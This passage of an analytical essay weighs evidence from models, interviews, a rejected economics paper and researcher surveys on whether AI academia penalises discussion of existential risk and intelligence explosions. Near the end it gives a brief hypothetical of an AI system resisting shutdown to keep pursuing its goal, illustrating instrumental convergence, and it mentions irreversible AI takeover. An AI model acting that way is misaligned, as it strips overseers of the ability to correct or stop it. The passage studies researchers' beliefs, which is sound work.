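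In other respects the example makes strict review look worse than it is, because a sound claim can get more than one chance. If five researchers independently put forward the same sound claim, each with a 30% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The chance is lower if reviewers share a prejudice and so make the same mistake. The division into sound and unsound claims is also crude. It suits a claim that machines will match people by 1990 better than a claim that there is a 5% chance of catastrophe, which could be sound even if no catastrophe came.

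### What counts as a distortion

Researchers can accept a claim without working on it. The allocation of research effort is how a field divides its people, papers and money among problems. A distortion is a gap between the actual allocation and the one that would yield the most value, given the evidence at the time. Under this definition, a topic's absence from the journals of 1990 was not a distortion if nobody could have known then that it would turn out to be vital in 2020.

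To apply this definition, consider a simple model in which the value of a field's research is the sum over topics of w × ln(e). Here e is the share of effort a topic receives, and w is its weight, which combines how much the topic matters with how much research on it can achieve. The logarithm represents diminishing returns. A little extra effort on a topic adds value at the rate w/e. If that rate were higher for one topic than for another, the field could gain by moving effort to the first, so at the best allocation the rate is the same for every topic. The best shares are therefore proportional to the weights.

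Suppose there are two topics, extreme scenarios with a weight of 0.1 and everything else with 0.9, so extreme scenarios deserve 10% of the effort. Suppose also that researchers divide their effort in proportion to perceived weights, which hype can raise and a career penalty can lower. If a penalty halves the perceived weight of extreme scenarios to 0.05, their share falls to 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%. If hype had already doubled the perceived weight to 0.2, the same penalty brings it back to 0.1 and the share to 10%.

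| What researchers face | Perceived weight | Share of effort | Equivalent cut in the whole field's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither hype nor penalty | 0.1 | 10% | none |
| Penalty that halves the weight | 0.05 | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| Hype that doubles the weight | 0.2 | 18.2% | 2.6% |
| Both | 0.1 | 10% | none |
| Penalty that cuts the weight to a tenth | 0.01 | 1.1% | 12.7% |

The same penalty can thus help or harm, depending on how much hype there is. The last column gives the across-the-board cut in research effort that would do as much harm as the misallocation. Halving the perceived weight of extreme scenarios does only as much harm as losing 1.8% of the field's effort, because the researchers it drives away do useful work on other topics. Cutting the weight to a tenth does about seven times as much harm. Evidence that a penalty exists is therefore not enough to show that it does much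 harm.

Hype and the penalty cancel in the table because they are set to equal strength and act on the same people, but they may not cancel in practice. Suppose half the field worked in companies that felt only the hype and half in universities that felt only the penalty. The average share would be 11.7%, which is close to the ideal, but universities would still be doing about half of what they should. If academics ask questions that companies don't want to ask, that loss would not show up in the average. Hype about products may also draw people into building AI systems without drawing anyone into studying the dangers, in which case there is no excess of danger research for the penalty to correct.

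The model is biased in favour of neglected topics. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the best allocation gives some effort to every topic with a positive weight, even a silly one. Replacing ln(e) with ln(1 + 20e) makes the value of the first bit of effort finite, and the best share for extreme scenarios falls from 10% to 6%. With ln(1 + 5e) the best share is zero, so a penalty that kept everyone away would do no harm. Which curve is closer to the truth depends on whether a few people can make progress on the subject with the methods they have.

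### Working on what most people doubt

None of this requires researchers to believe in extreme scenarios before they study them. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990) that a scientific community can do better if some members pursue an approach that the evidence disfavours. As an invented example, suppose 100 researchers all think that the standard approach to a problem has an 80% chance of being right and an unpopular one has a 20% chance. Only one can be right, and n people working on the right approach solve the problem with probability n/(n + 10). If everyone takes the standard approach, the chance of success is 0.8 × 100/110, or 73%. If 30 of them work on the unpopular approach, even though they also think it is probably wrong, the chance rises to 0.8 × 70/80 + 0.2 × 30/40, or 85%, which is the highest chance that any split gives.

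Someone who only wants to be on the right approach will not volunteer to be one of the 30. Kitcher saw that less noble motives, such as a desire for fame, could help, because a crowded approach leaves each person little chance of credit. Michael Strevens, in "The Role of the Priority Rule in Science" (2003), argued that the scientific custom of crediting whoever makes a discovery first encourages a sensible division of labour. In the example, if one person takes all the credit and everyone on the successful approach is equally likely to be that person, researchers will move to the unpopular approach until it has 14 people, which makes the chance of success 83%. A career penalty that halved the credit available for the unpopular approach would leave only 3 people on it and reduce the chance of success to 77%.

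So a field can be full of sceptics and still be doing well. It is best for the field that 70 people avoid the unpopular approach, provided they don't interfere with the 30 who work on it. But if the approach has only a 2% chance of being right, the best number of people on it is 5, and below about 0.8% it is none. A sceptic who puts the chance that low can accept Kitcher's argument and still want nobody to work on it.

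The example also assumes that researchers share a problem and would recognise its solution. This assumption fits rival ideas about how to build general intelligence better than it fits research on catastrophe. If researchers prevented a disaster, perhaps nobody would know that it would otherwise have happened, and the researchers would not get the credit that draws people away from crowded approaches. Too few people might then work on such risks, even if no colleague disapproved.

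### Whose value?

Both the filter and the allocation model depend on a judgement of what research is worth, and people disagree about that. Narayanan and Kapoor note in *AI as Normal Technology* that some people regard extinction as unfathomably bad because it would prevent all future lives. If counting those lives made extreme scenarios ten times as important, their weight would rise from 0.1 to 1 and their best share of effort from 10% to 53%. Someone who counted them this way would see a severe distortion in the 10% allocation that others consider ideal. Assigning the future infinite value would give extreme scenarios all the effort, which most people would regard as a reason to reject the calculation.

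There is some evidence that values are not the main source of disagreement about the risk itself. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI made on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, taken from a total of 209, and found that the speakers differed mainly over forecasts and over cause and effect. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treated extinction as unacceptable but disagreed about questions such as how fast AI would advance and whether people could recover from its failures.

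If AI academics resemble these guests, better evidence could in principle narrow their disagreement about the weights. But podcast guests are an unusual sample, and Koçak and colleagues found that speakers left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated, so the programs had to infer them. The guests were also discussing how dangerous AI is, not how to spend a research budget. Two people who both consider extinction unacceptable might still disagree about how many doctoral students should study it instead of improving cancer diagnosis.

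## First-hand accounts: published cases, interviews and fieldwork

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) came close to asking researchers whether they have felt a penalty for discussing extreme scenarios, which models alone cannot establish. In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 researchers about one such scenario, an intelligence explosion that starts when AI systems take over the work of AI researchers. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and the interviewers promised anonymity. Seven participants worked at frontier labs and four had previously done so. Nine were academics (three professors, a postdoctoral fellow and five doctoral students), and the other five worked for other companies or nonprofits.

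### Derision, funding and the view from the labs

One of the doctoral students said that people who raised such themes in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although the same ideas circulated "quite liberally in Silicon Valley". Such derision counts as a penalty here because it targets the person without addressing the claim. However, the student described only a risk and gave no example of it happening.

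A scientist at a frontier lab made a more serious charge, saying that in an academic setting "you can't talk about this" for fear of losing funding "or something". The scientist does not work at a university, and "or something" suggests an impression more than a known case. None of the academics whom Field and colleagues quote reported losing a grant.

Other academics described something milder. A professor said that scepticism was part of academic culture, and that if you aren't criticising, people think you don't know enough. That habit would work against bold claims on any subject. Another doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers even thought about the problem. A researcher may lose very little by raising a subject that colleagues ignore, though their inattention can feel like disapproval. Field and colleagues write that academic scepticism extends to seeing intelligence explosion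 scenarios as professionally risky, but among the academics they quote, only the student who feared derision clearly said so.

All the participants who worked at frontier labs reported regular discussions of how AI might improve itself, and they said their employers encouraged these. One was impressed that the leaders raised their own worries unprompted. The scientist who mentioned funding said that even colleagues who don't believe in AGI join these discussions.

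Sceptical participants replied that labs have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do, because they answer to investors as academics answer to reviewers. A startup founder said that labs need to raise another $20 billion every year and manage their investors' expectations. The founder was explaining why labs would release their best models rather than keep them secret, but the incentive is the same. If the prospect of explosive progress helps labs raise money, their encouragement to discuss it is no more reliable than a professor's derision as evidence of whether it will happen.

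Lab scientists may also know more. A former lab scientist said that people inside the labs had seen the technology two years ago and two years before that, and had watched the arguments against further progress prove false. The interviews can't show how much of the labs' confidence comes from this experience and how much from incentives.

Some lab participants raised a third possibility when they said that "deep believers" often leave universities for labs. Suppose a university has 100 AI researchers, 20 of whom expect an intelligence explosion. If 15 of those 20 leave, believers fall from 20% of the university's AI researchers to about 6%, even though nobody has changed their mind or been punished. Derision could still be one of the reasons they leave.

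A professor from China said that people on the social network Weibo did not think an intelligence explosion was possible, and that Chinese AI companies cared about applications and making money. Several participants reported similar scepticism in Germany and the United Kingdom. If Chinese companies are sceptical too, the divide is not simply between universities and industry, and it may have as much to do with Silicon Valley as with academia. Field and colleagues admit that they have little data on this.

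### What the interviews can bear

Field and colleagues found technical scepticism about explosive growth in 16 of the 25 interviews. Participants mentioned shortages of computing power and data, and many thought that coming up with good research ideas would be harder to automate than carrying them out. One doctoral student argued that current language models couldn't produce groundbreaking ideas, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will prove groundbreaking. Yampolskiy's classification of sceptics has no category for informed disagreement of this kind.

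Despite doubts about an explosion, 20 of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Even if the other five were all academics, at least four of the nine academics must have been among the 20. These academics were willing to express serious concern in a confidential interview, but the interviewers did not ask whether they would do the same in a department seminar.

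None of the 14 core questions mentioned stigma. The closest was whether participants and their colleagues regularly talked about automating AI research, and whether they were worried or excited. This makes the student's remark more credible, because no interviewer had suggested it. But we can't infer anything from the other academics' silence, since they may have had similar experiences and no occasion to mention them.

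The sample has more serious problems. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 157 did not take part. Some may have stayed away because the subject embarrassed them, which would make the interviews understate the penalty. People with a grievance may have been keener to talk, which would make the interviews overstate it. Seven participants came from a literature search for phrases such as "intelligence explosion", eight from conference workshops, and ten from other participants' recommendations and contacts made through MATS, a training programme for AI alignment researchers that also funded the study. The literature search would have missed researchers who had been put off publishing on such subjects.

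Field alone sorted the transcripts into themes, so no second reader checked the sorting. The team used Claude to classify participants' positions for the figures, and Claude is made by Anthropic, one of the frontier labs in the study. These are reasons not to rely on the exact counts, though they don't cast doubt on the quotations.

The study also contains evidence that part of the subject has become respectable. Field and colleagues note that ICML, one of the most prestigious machine-learning conferences, accepted a workshop on "AI with Recursive Self Improvement" for 2026. They had recruited people from 2024 workshops at two similar conferences, including one on models that improve themselves without human supervision. Academics can therefore use the field's leading venues to present work on how to make a system improve itself, but the student expected people to deride talk of an intelligence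 explosion.

If academic AI research penalises claims about where self-improvement would lead, but not work on the techniques, it would steer researchers towards building self-improving systems and away from asking what would happen if they worked. One quotation and a few workshops are not enough to establish that the penalty works this way. But this would be a worse distortion than a penalty on the whole subject, because it would hold back work on the dangers without slowing the technology that creates them.

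### Before ChatGPT

An older set of interviews offers a better sample of the field. In February and March 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers. Gates found 92 of them through papers submitted in 2021 to ICML or NeurIPS, another leading conference, and the other five through recommendations. About two-thirds worked only in universities, and doctoral students were the largest group. Gates did not select researchers for having written about extreme scenarios, though people could still decline to be interviewed.

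Gates asked whether AI would ever be able to replace people in all current jobs, and if so when. Three-quarters of the researchers said at some point in the conversation that it would, though many of them expected it to take more than 50 years. Gates also raised the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. At some point, 57% said the argument was valid. Many researchers therefore expected such systems, and even saw a danger in them, well before it became common to discuss this in public.

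The interviews suggest that much of that gap comes from people not knowing the field exists, although pluralistic ignorance would produce the same gap. Thirty of the people who found the argument valid had never heard of AI alignment, the research area devoted to the problem, so they weren't avoiding it for fear of ridicule. Their colleagues' silence could still be part of the reason, since people seldom hear about a subject that nobody around them mentions.

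When Gates asked interviewees whether they might work on alignment, 13 of 55 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Those who weren't interested said that they had other priorities and skills, that they would want to see examples of the problem in existing systems, or that they were too far from the forefront of such work. These answers are consistent with a lack of usable methods and ordinary specialisation. Fear of colleagues' opinions was not among the main reasons, though people may be reluctant to admit to it, and "incentives" could include career prospects. Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments, so 13 of 55 probably overstates interest across the field.

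Five or six months later, 51% of participants said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Some may have been polite, since they were reporting to the project that had interviewed them. Even so, a single conversation should have little effect on people who have already weighed and rejected the arguments, and more on people who took their view from those around them or had never needed one. Hirshleifer and Teoh's work on informational cascades, in which a small shock can overturn a consensus, suggests something similar.

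Gates also asked the researchers what beliefs about AI they would want their colleagues to hold, according to Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar*, the announcement of a talk on the first 70 or so interviews. Such a question lets people complain about a taboo without suggesting that there is one. Field and colleagues would have learnt more about the penalty if they had asked something similar.

### A paper that seven editors turned away

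The most detailed case of rejection comes from economics. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) asked how much a society should spend to reduce the risk that AI wipes out humanity, and how much of that risk it should accept in return for faster economic growth. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of extinction or a comparable disaster. They imagined a benevolent planner who weighs the benefits of transformative AI against the danger.

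The answer depends mainly on whether there is a limit to how much good wealth can do. Suppose, for illustration, that a year of life is worth 1 today and would be worth 1.25 with unlimited wealth. The technology is then worth building only if its probability of causing extinction is below 20%, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If wealth could go on making life better without limit, a planner might accept a much larger risk. Growiec and Prettner considered a limit more realistic, and concluded that the planner would pay a great deal to make extinction less likely and might prefer not to develop the technology at all.

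Jakub Growiec, a professor at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, later described their attempts to publish the paper. Audiences at conferences and seminars had liked it, but journal editors rejected it seven times without sending it to referees, a practice known as desk rejection. When a journal finally sent it to referees, two gave unfavourable reviews and the journal rejected it.

One of the desk rejections came from *Futures*, a journal for the interdisciplinary study of the future, which replied that the results were of potential interest but the topic was outside its scope. Of the responses Growiec reported, this one looks most like avoidance of the subject, because human extinction seems to fall well within the scope of such a journal.

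Seven desk rejections in a row are weaker evidence than they may seem. If journals desk-rejected 60% of comparable papers and decided independently, an ordinary paper would be rejected seven times in a row about 3% of the time. If they rejected 80%, this would happen about 21% of the time. Authors who have had such a run are also more likely to write about their experience than other authors.

The referees complained that the probabilities in the paper were "highly subjective" and lacked empirical support. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same objection to such figures, and an economist might raise it about any model that depends on a number nobody can measure. Growiec answered that these probabilities have to be subjective because there are no past extinctions to count. He added that his argument doesn't rely on a particular value, since in most circumstances even a very small risk justifies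 more spending. His reply is fair up to a point, but the conclusion still requires that the risk is not negligible and that the spending would reduce it, and a referee may reasonably ask for evidence of both.

One referee also thought two concepts were too abstract: alignment (here, the compatibility of an AI's goals with human flourishing) and corrigibility (roughly, its openness to correction). Asking for clearer definitions is normal, but the referee also wanted "actionable technical or institutional implementation pathways". That is an odd demand to make of a paper about how much a solution would be worth, since economists can estimate the value of a vaccine without explaining how to make it.

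A reviewer also objected that it was "overly absolute" to assume that an AI takeover could never be reversed. Economists routinely ask one another to relax assumptions like this, and this one matters because a temporary takeover that people survived would do less harm than a permanent one. Growiec responded with a joke about film heroes, but in the April 2026 version he and Prettner argue that a takeover would be irreversible because AI capabilities would continue to grow much faster than human ones.

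Apart from the demand for implementation, these were ordinary methodological objections, and none of the passages Growiec quoted mocked the authors. He did complain that one review consisted of four short, hostile sentences. A referee could have used these objections as cover for disliking the subject, or for disliking the paper for some other reason.

Growiec blamed journals' preference for empirical studies and suggested that the thought of extinction frightens editors, though he offered no direct evidence that it does. In a comment elsewhere, he gave a simpler explanation, saying that reviewers hate unfamiliar setups, editors avoid risk, and small changes to the existing literature are much easier to publish. This would be a problem for anyone with an unorthodox model of the economy.

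Another researcher, replying to his account, reported getting about ten papers on transformative AI through peer review after many rejections, and thought work on surviving a nuclear winter was even harder to publish. Nuclear weapons are not usually seen as science fiction, so if the comparison holds, the difficulty may have less to do with AI than with catastrophes in general, or with models of events that have never happened.

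The paper has since been accepted. Growiec lists it as a 2026 article in *Economic Modelling*, free to read, and the replication files went online in May 2026. The abstract is slightly milder than in April 2025, when Growiec and Prettner called current efforts on AI safety "vastly insufficient". A year later they called them "insufficient". A referee may have asked for the change, or they may have decided on it themselves. Their introduction still describes an "alarming underinvestment" in safety research.

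Other details count against the idea of a ban. Growiec and Prettner thank Poland's National Science Centre, a public funder, for a grant whose title includes the question of whether AGI will "Bring Extinction or Cornucopia". Growiec had already addressed the subject in an economics journal, in *Existential risk from transformative AI* (2024). He also credited Chad Jones, a Stanford economist, with using his reputation to warn the profession about existential risk in a leading journal, which fits the theory that established people can speak more freely.

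The case does show delay and extra work, which are harder on some researchers than others. A professor can get through eight rejections, but a researcher on a three-year contract might drop the paper after the third and write something safer. However, this happened in economics and neighbouring fields, and AI researchers have their own venues and reviewers, so we can't infer from Growiec's experience how a machine-learning conference would have treated a comparable paper.

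### Penalties in other directions

Critics of AI's present harms also feel that the field penalises them. *Abstracted Away* (Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa, 2026) is an autoethnography, in which three graduate students at Cornell and Stanford analyse their own experience. Over six months they recorded 16 hours of discussion about their time in AI research. Each separately sorted the notes into themes, and together they chose three episodes to describe.

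The first took place in an undergraduate data science course. In an assignment on medical records, students had to delete the people whose data were unusual so that a model of insurance risk would fit the rest better. They also had a discussion question about who was being left out, but their answers did not change the procedure. Raman and colleagues noticed that they belonged to some of the groups being deleted. They could not contest the instruction because an automatic grader marked the work.

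The second episode is closer to the experience of the student who feared derision. Early in graduate school, Raman and colleagues learnt how armies and police forces could use research on computer vision, and began to ask whether some of it should be done at all. More established researchers advised them to build "ethical" versions of the technology. Some warned them against becoming merely the "ethics person", whose technical skills others would discount. Raman and colleagues worried about seeming naive. They believe the field has an unwritten ideal of a "real" AI researcher, who invents new methods within the dominant research agenda, and that people who criticise the agenda fall short of this ideal.

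"Naive" is gentler than "crackpot", but both words judge the person speaking. The two complaints are otherwise quite different. Distrust of grand predictions might explain why academics would deride talk of an intelligence explosion, but it can't explain coolness towards someone who points out a documented military use of computer vision. A broader explanation is that the field rewards technical contributions much more than asking what they will do to the world. Discussion of extreme scenarios would then be penalised both because the scenarios are hard to test and because they are about consequences. This would also explain why a workshop on self-improving systems can be respectable when talk of where those systems lead is not.

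Three people's experience is weak evidence for such a general claim, and Raman and colleagues say they are not offering a general theory. They left out many details to protect people's identities, so readers can't judge the episodes for themselves, and the mentors' accounts are missing. They felt that the mentors cared about them, which suggests that a penalty can take the form of kind advice to junior researchers. But a mentor who warns that others will look down on ethics work is predicting their reaction, and could be wrong. If enough mentors gave the same mistaken warning, students would avoid the work even though hardly anyone looked down on it.

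The third episode took place in a reading group at Stanford's education school, where the three authors finally felt at ease. The group was discussing a paper that connected the pursuit of AGI with eugenics. A researcher who took AGI seriously might well have kept quiet there, perhaps mistakenly, since the group welcomed criticism of a paper's values and assumptions. A conference on AI and ethics co-sponsored by the AAAI accepted *Abstracted Away*, so critics of present harms do have venues that reward their work.

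People who worry about existential risk have also built institutions, and on a larger scale. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines a community that formed around existential risk, AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The paper looks at four ways the community's ideas develop and spread: online community-building (including career advice and web forums), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

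Each of these can also give a person status. A student who got her career advice, first readers and prize money from people who take existential risk seriously has something to lose if she decides the risk is small. She is in a similar position to the junior researcher in the theoretical example, except that here doubt could hurt her career. This is an inference from how the community works, and a community can reward belief without punishing doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly remark that a high probability of doom has become a signal of commitment, but they are outsiders and opponents.

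Status in this community may matter well beyond it. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* credits the community's culture with driving much of today's research and policymaking. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk avoided academia's problems by building their own intellectual ecosystem, but may have lost some of academia's strengths. Growiec similarly feared that, without peer review, blog posts and videos would settle the debate.

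Once the researchers who minded the derision have left for a lab or a nonprofit organisation, fewer people remain in universities to complain about it. Complaints from academics could therefore become rarer even if the penalty stayed just as severe.

### The projects nobody described

If social penalties keep academics away from extreme scenarios, some should report in interviews that they dropped or renamed a project, or felt freer once they had tenure. None of the researchers quoted here describes dropping work on an extreme scenario for fear of how colleagues would react. The student who spoke of derision took part in a study of intelligence explosions, and Growiec kept submitting his paper until a journal accepted it. Raman and colleagues did turn away from the dominant research agenda, but because of their values and despite the warnings.

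These accounts are good evidence that some researchers feel a penalty, and they suggest how it reaches them, but they can't establish how many feel it. Only one of the nine academics Field and colleagues interviewed is on record as fearing derision. Even if the nine had been a random sample and all had been asked about it, that result would be statistically compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to nearly half. The most important testimony would come from people who considered the subject and gave it up, and a search for papers on intelligence explosions will not find them.

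## Surveys: what researchers believe and what they think their peers believe

The interviews did not show how many AI researchers hide opinions from their colleagues. If pluralistic ignorance keeps them quiet, a survey that asks researchers both what they think and what they expect their colleagues to think will show that they greatly underestimate how many colleagues hold these opinions.

### What language researchers guessed

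*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey, run in May and June 2022, of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The team included Samuel Bowman, who had complained of underclaiming the year before. Respondents said whether they agreed, fully or weakly, with each of 32 statements. They also guessed what share of the field's active authors would agree, choosing one of five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. The team calculated the average guess using the midpoint of each band. The figures below are for the 327 respondents who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, and leave out anyone who declined to take a side.

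| Statement, in brief | Average guess | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding AGI and its benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% |
| Recent work on large models is a significant step towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
| Decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
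| Scaled-up versions of existing techniques could solve any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% |
| Future NLP research will be good for the world | 71% | 87% |

Respondents' guesses about their peers' views on the importance of AGI and on catastrophe were almost exactly right. This counts against the idea that most NLP researchers in 2022 cared about AGI but thought hardly anyone else did. The method can detect large misjudgements, as it did for scaling. Respondents expected nearly half their colleagues to think that scaling would solve any important language problem, but only about one in six did.

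The average guess about transformation was 16 points too low, which looks more like pluralistic ignorance. But it was still a majority, so most respondents probably didn't think their colleagues rejected the idea. The gap is also typical of this survey. At least 70% of respondents agreed with nine of the 32 statements, and the average guess was too low for all nine, by between 14 and 29 points. Respondents also underestimated by 16 points the support for the claim that NLP research will do good, which is not a risky opinion to express. Michael and colleagues suggest that such gaps may arise because people who are unsure guess something near the middle.

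An accurate average can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the 58% who wanted AGI to be a priority had guessed, on average, that 40% of the field wanted this, and the other 42% had guessed 78%. The overall average would match the actual 56%, although people with the majority view would have thought they were in the minority. This pattern is unlikely, since people tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions. Separate averages for the two groups would show whether it occurred, but the paper's main figures combine them.

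A more serious limitation is that respondents guessed how their colleagues would vote, not how they would treat someone who raised the subject. An author who knows how divided her field is may still have reason to be careful. If 58% of researchers think AGI should be a priority and a journal picks three reviewers at random, the chance that at least one of them disagrees is 1 − 0.58³, or 80%, but nobody asked respondents whether such a reviewer would mark her paper down.

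The longer first version of *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of why false beliefs about colleagues matter: someone early in her career may avoid a topic she thinks important because she expects the community not to value it. She is in much the same position as the junior researcher in the theoretical example. This concern was a reason for running the survey, but none of the 32 statements tests whether researchers avoid topics in this way.

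The 36% is also hard to interpret because it mixes opinions about danger with reactions to the question's wording. Michael and colleagues let respondents use their own definitions of AGI, and "plausibly" can mean anything from barely possible to fairly likely. Some respondents thought the comparison with nuclear war was too strong and said they would have agreed with something milder. Others objected that AI systems don't make decisions, because people choose how to build and use them.

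According to Michael and colleagues, 23% of respondents thought change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution was plausible but denied that AGI should be a priority. These respondents rejected the usual vocabulary for a transformative future, so measuring interest in extreme scenarios by looking for the term AGI could miss them.

### How probable researchers think a catastrophe is

More than a year later, in October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers for probabilities in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 2,778 respondents had recently published in six leading AI venues. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would bring about something as bad as human extinction. One version asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".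 *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) quotes and criticises this version.

Researchers as a group would not give these answers if they thought such outcomes absurd. Most respondents were optimists, in that 68% thought good outcomes from very advanced AI more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. About a third of all respondents (48% of 68%) therefore expected things to go well and also saw a real chance of disaster.

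Other surveys have found the same combination. In the NLP survey, 23% of respondents thought both that their field would do good and that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey by Bao and others in which 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits.

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to assess an argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave the argument a roughly even chance of being broadly correct. Estimates were lower for more specific questions. Asked to suppose that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of dramatically faster technological progress within two years,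 and a 10% chance of AI vastly better than people at every profession by then. The doctoral student who expected colleagues to deride talk of an intelligence explosion was therefore worried about raising an idea that the typical author at leading venues thought unlikely but possible.

These numbers may be unreliable. A change of wording moved the share of worried respondents by 13 percentage points, and the same survey's forecasts of when machines will surpass people differ by about seventy years depending on whether the question is about tasks or occupations. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, remarks that AI researchers show far less concern in public than one would expect if half of them saw a 10% chance of their work ending in existential catastrophe. A taboo would explain the mismatch, but a commenter offered the alternative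 explanation that researchers will give a number when asked without actually believing it.

Michael and colleagues have a similar doubt about their own results, which they think reflect a mixture of belief and "signaling behavior". Someone who agrees that AGI matters may partly be showing which camp she belongs to. Surveys would then be a poor way to judge the risk, but they would still give a fair idea of how researchers align themselves. If almost everyone thought concern about AGI was disreputable, respondents who wanted to look sensible would have denied being concerned, and most of the NLP respondents didn't.

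### Why 3% and 78% can both be right

Two recent surveys seem to contradict each other. Severin Field, who later led the interviews about intelligence explosions, surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). The paper reports that 78% agreed with the statement "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", though its detailed results give 77%. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and only about 3% of the 3,718 who answered named existential risk. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%).

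The questions differ enough to explain the results. If 100 researchers all worried most about misuse and second most about extinction, none would mention extinction when asked for their greatest worry, but all would say it concerned them if asked directly. Field's statement is also about what the profession should attend to rather than what troubles the respondent personally. And an optimist who gives extinction a 5% chance has little reason to name it ahead of harms she already sees.

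The O'Donovan survey is good evidence that most researchers have priorities other than the existential threat of AI, but it can't show that they are unconcerned about a threat they might rank second or fifth. Karanam's post about the survey, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, therefore goes too far when it answers "Our survey suggests not". O'Donovan and colleagues also infer that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal" technology and not as a potential superintelligence, but respondents' greatest worries can't establish that either.

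The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting by hand, reports that existential risk came to 3.4%, with separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together these make 10.4%, or somewhat less, because one answer could go into up to three categories. That is about as large as the biggest single category, malicious use. But not all of these answers concern disaster. One person in the advanced AI category wrote only that AGI was the most interesting topic. Conversely, someone whose answer was sorted under jobs feared mass unemployment with perhaps "no way out", which could well be an extreme scenario as defined here.

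More respondents named hype (5.1%) than existential risk as their greatest worry. One complained that people overhype AI or think it evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". So some researchers distrust grand claims even when answering a questionnaire, with no colleagues to impress. These answers don't show whether they would penalise a colleague for making such claims.

Field's 78% can be misread in the opposite direction, as the share of experts who think a catastrophe is likely. It doesn't measure that, or how many would want a doctoral student to work on catastrophic risks. People tend to agree with statements put to them, and 43% of the same experts agreed that "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, since 78% and 43% add up to more than 100%. They weren't necessarily being inconsistent, because a risk can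 be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

### Universities, companies and unfamiliar ideas

The surveys don't show that academics worry less than people in industry. We would expect them to worry less if a penalty in universities shaped what they privately believe. Karanam reports that about the same share of each group named existential risk. Field asked respondents how much they agreed, on a five-point scale, that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Academics averaged 3.95 and industry respondents 3.71, though there were only 18 industry respondents.

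This leaves the possibility that academics and lab scientists hold similar opinions and only the lab scientists feel free to voice them, as some of Field's later interviews suggest. However, neither survey separates frontier labs from other companies, so a programmer at a bank and a researcher at Anthropic would both count as industry, even though their views may be very different.

Field himself emphasises unfamiliarity. He asked how well respondents knew the idea of instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals whatever their main objective. An AI system whose only goal is to prove theorems would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't prove theorems once it is off. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of experts "had heard of" the idea, but in his detailed results 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard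 of it or had only heard of it. Among academics, that 63% rose to 70%.

Respondents could accept the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term, and 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced systems. But Field found that people who knew less about instrumental convergence were more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and he suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the literature.

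His evidence for this is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Sceptics may also have skipped the literature because they already doubted it. Familiarity was not significantly correlated with thinking that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Field also randomly gave respondents one of four short readings: a passage by Stuart Russell on alignment, one by the technologist Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary news article about AI. The readings had no clear effect on opinions, but only 87 people got past that stage, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Half of Gates's interviewees reported that a conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but Gates had no comparison group, and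 a conversation can address objections that a short passage doesn't.

### Who answered

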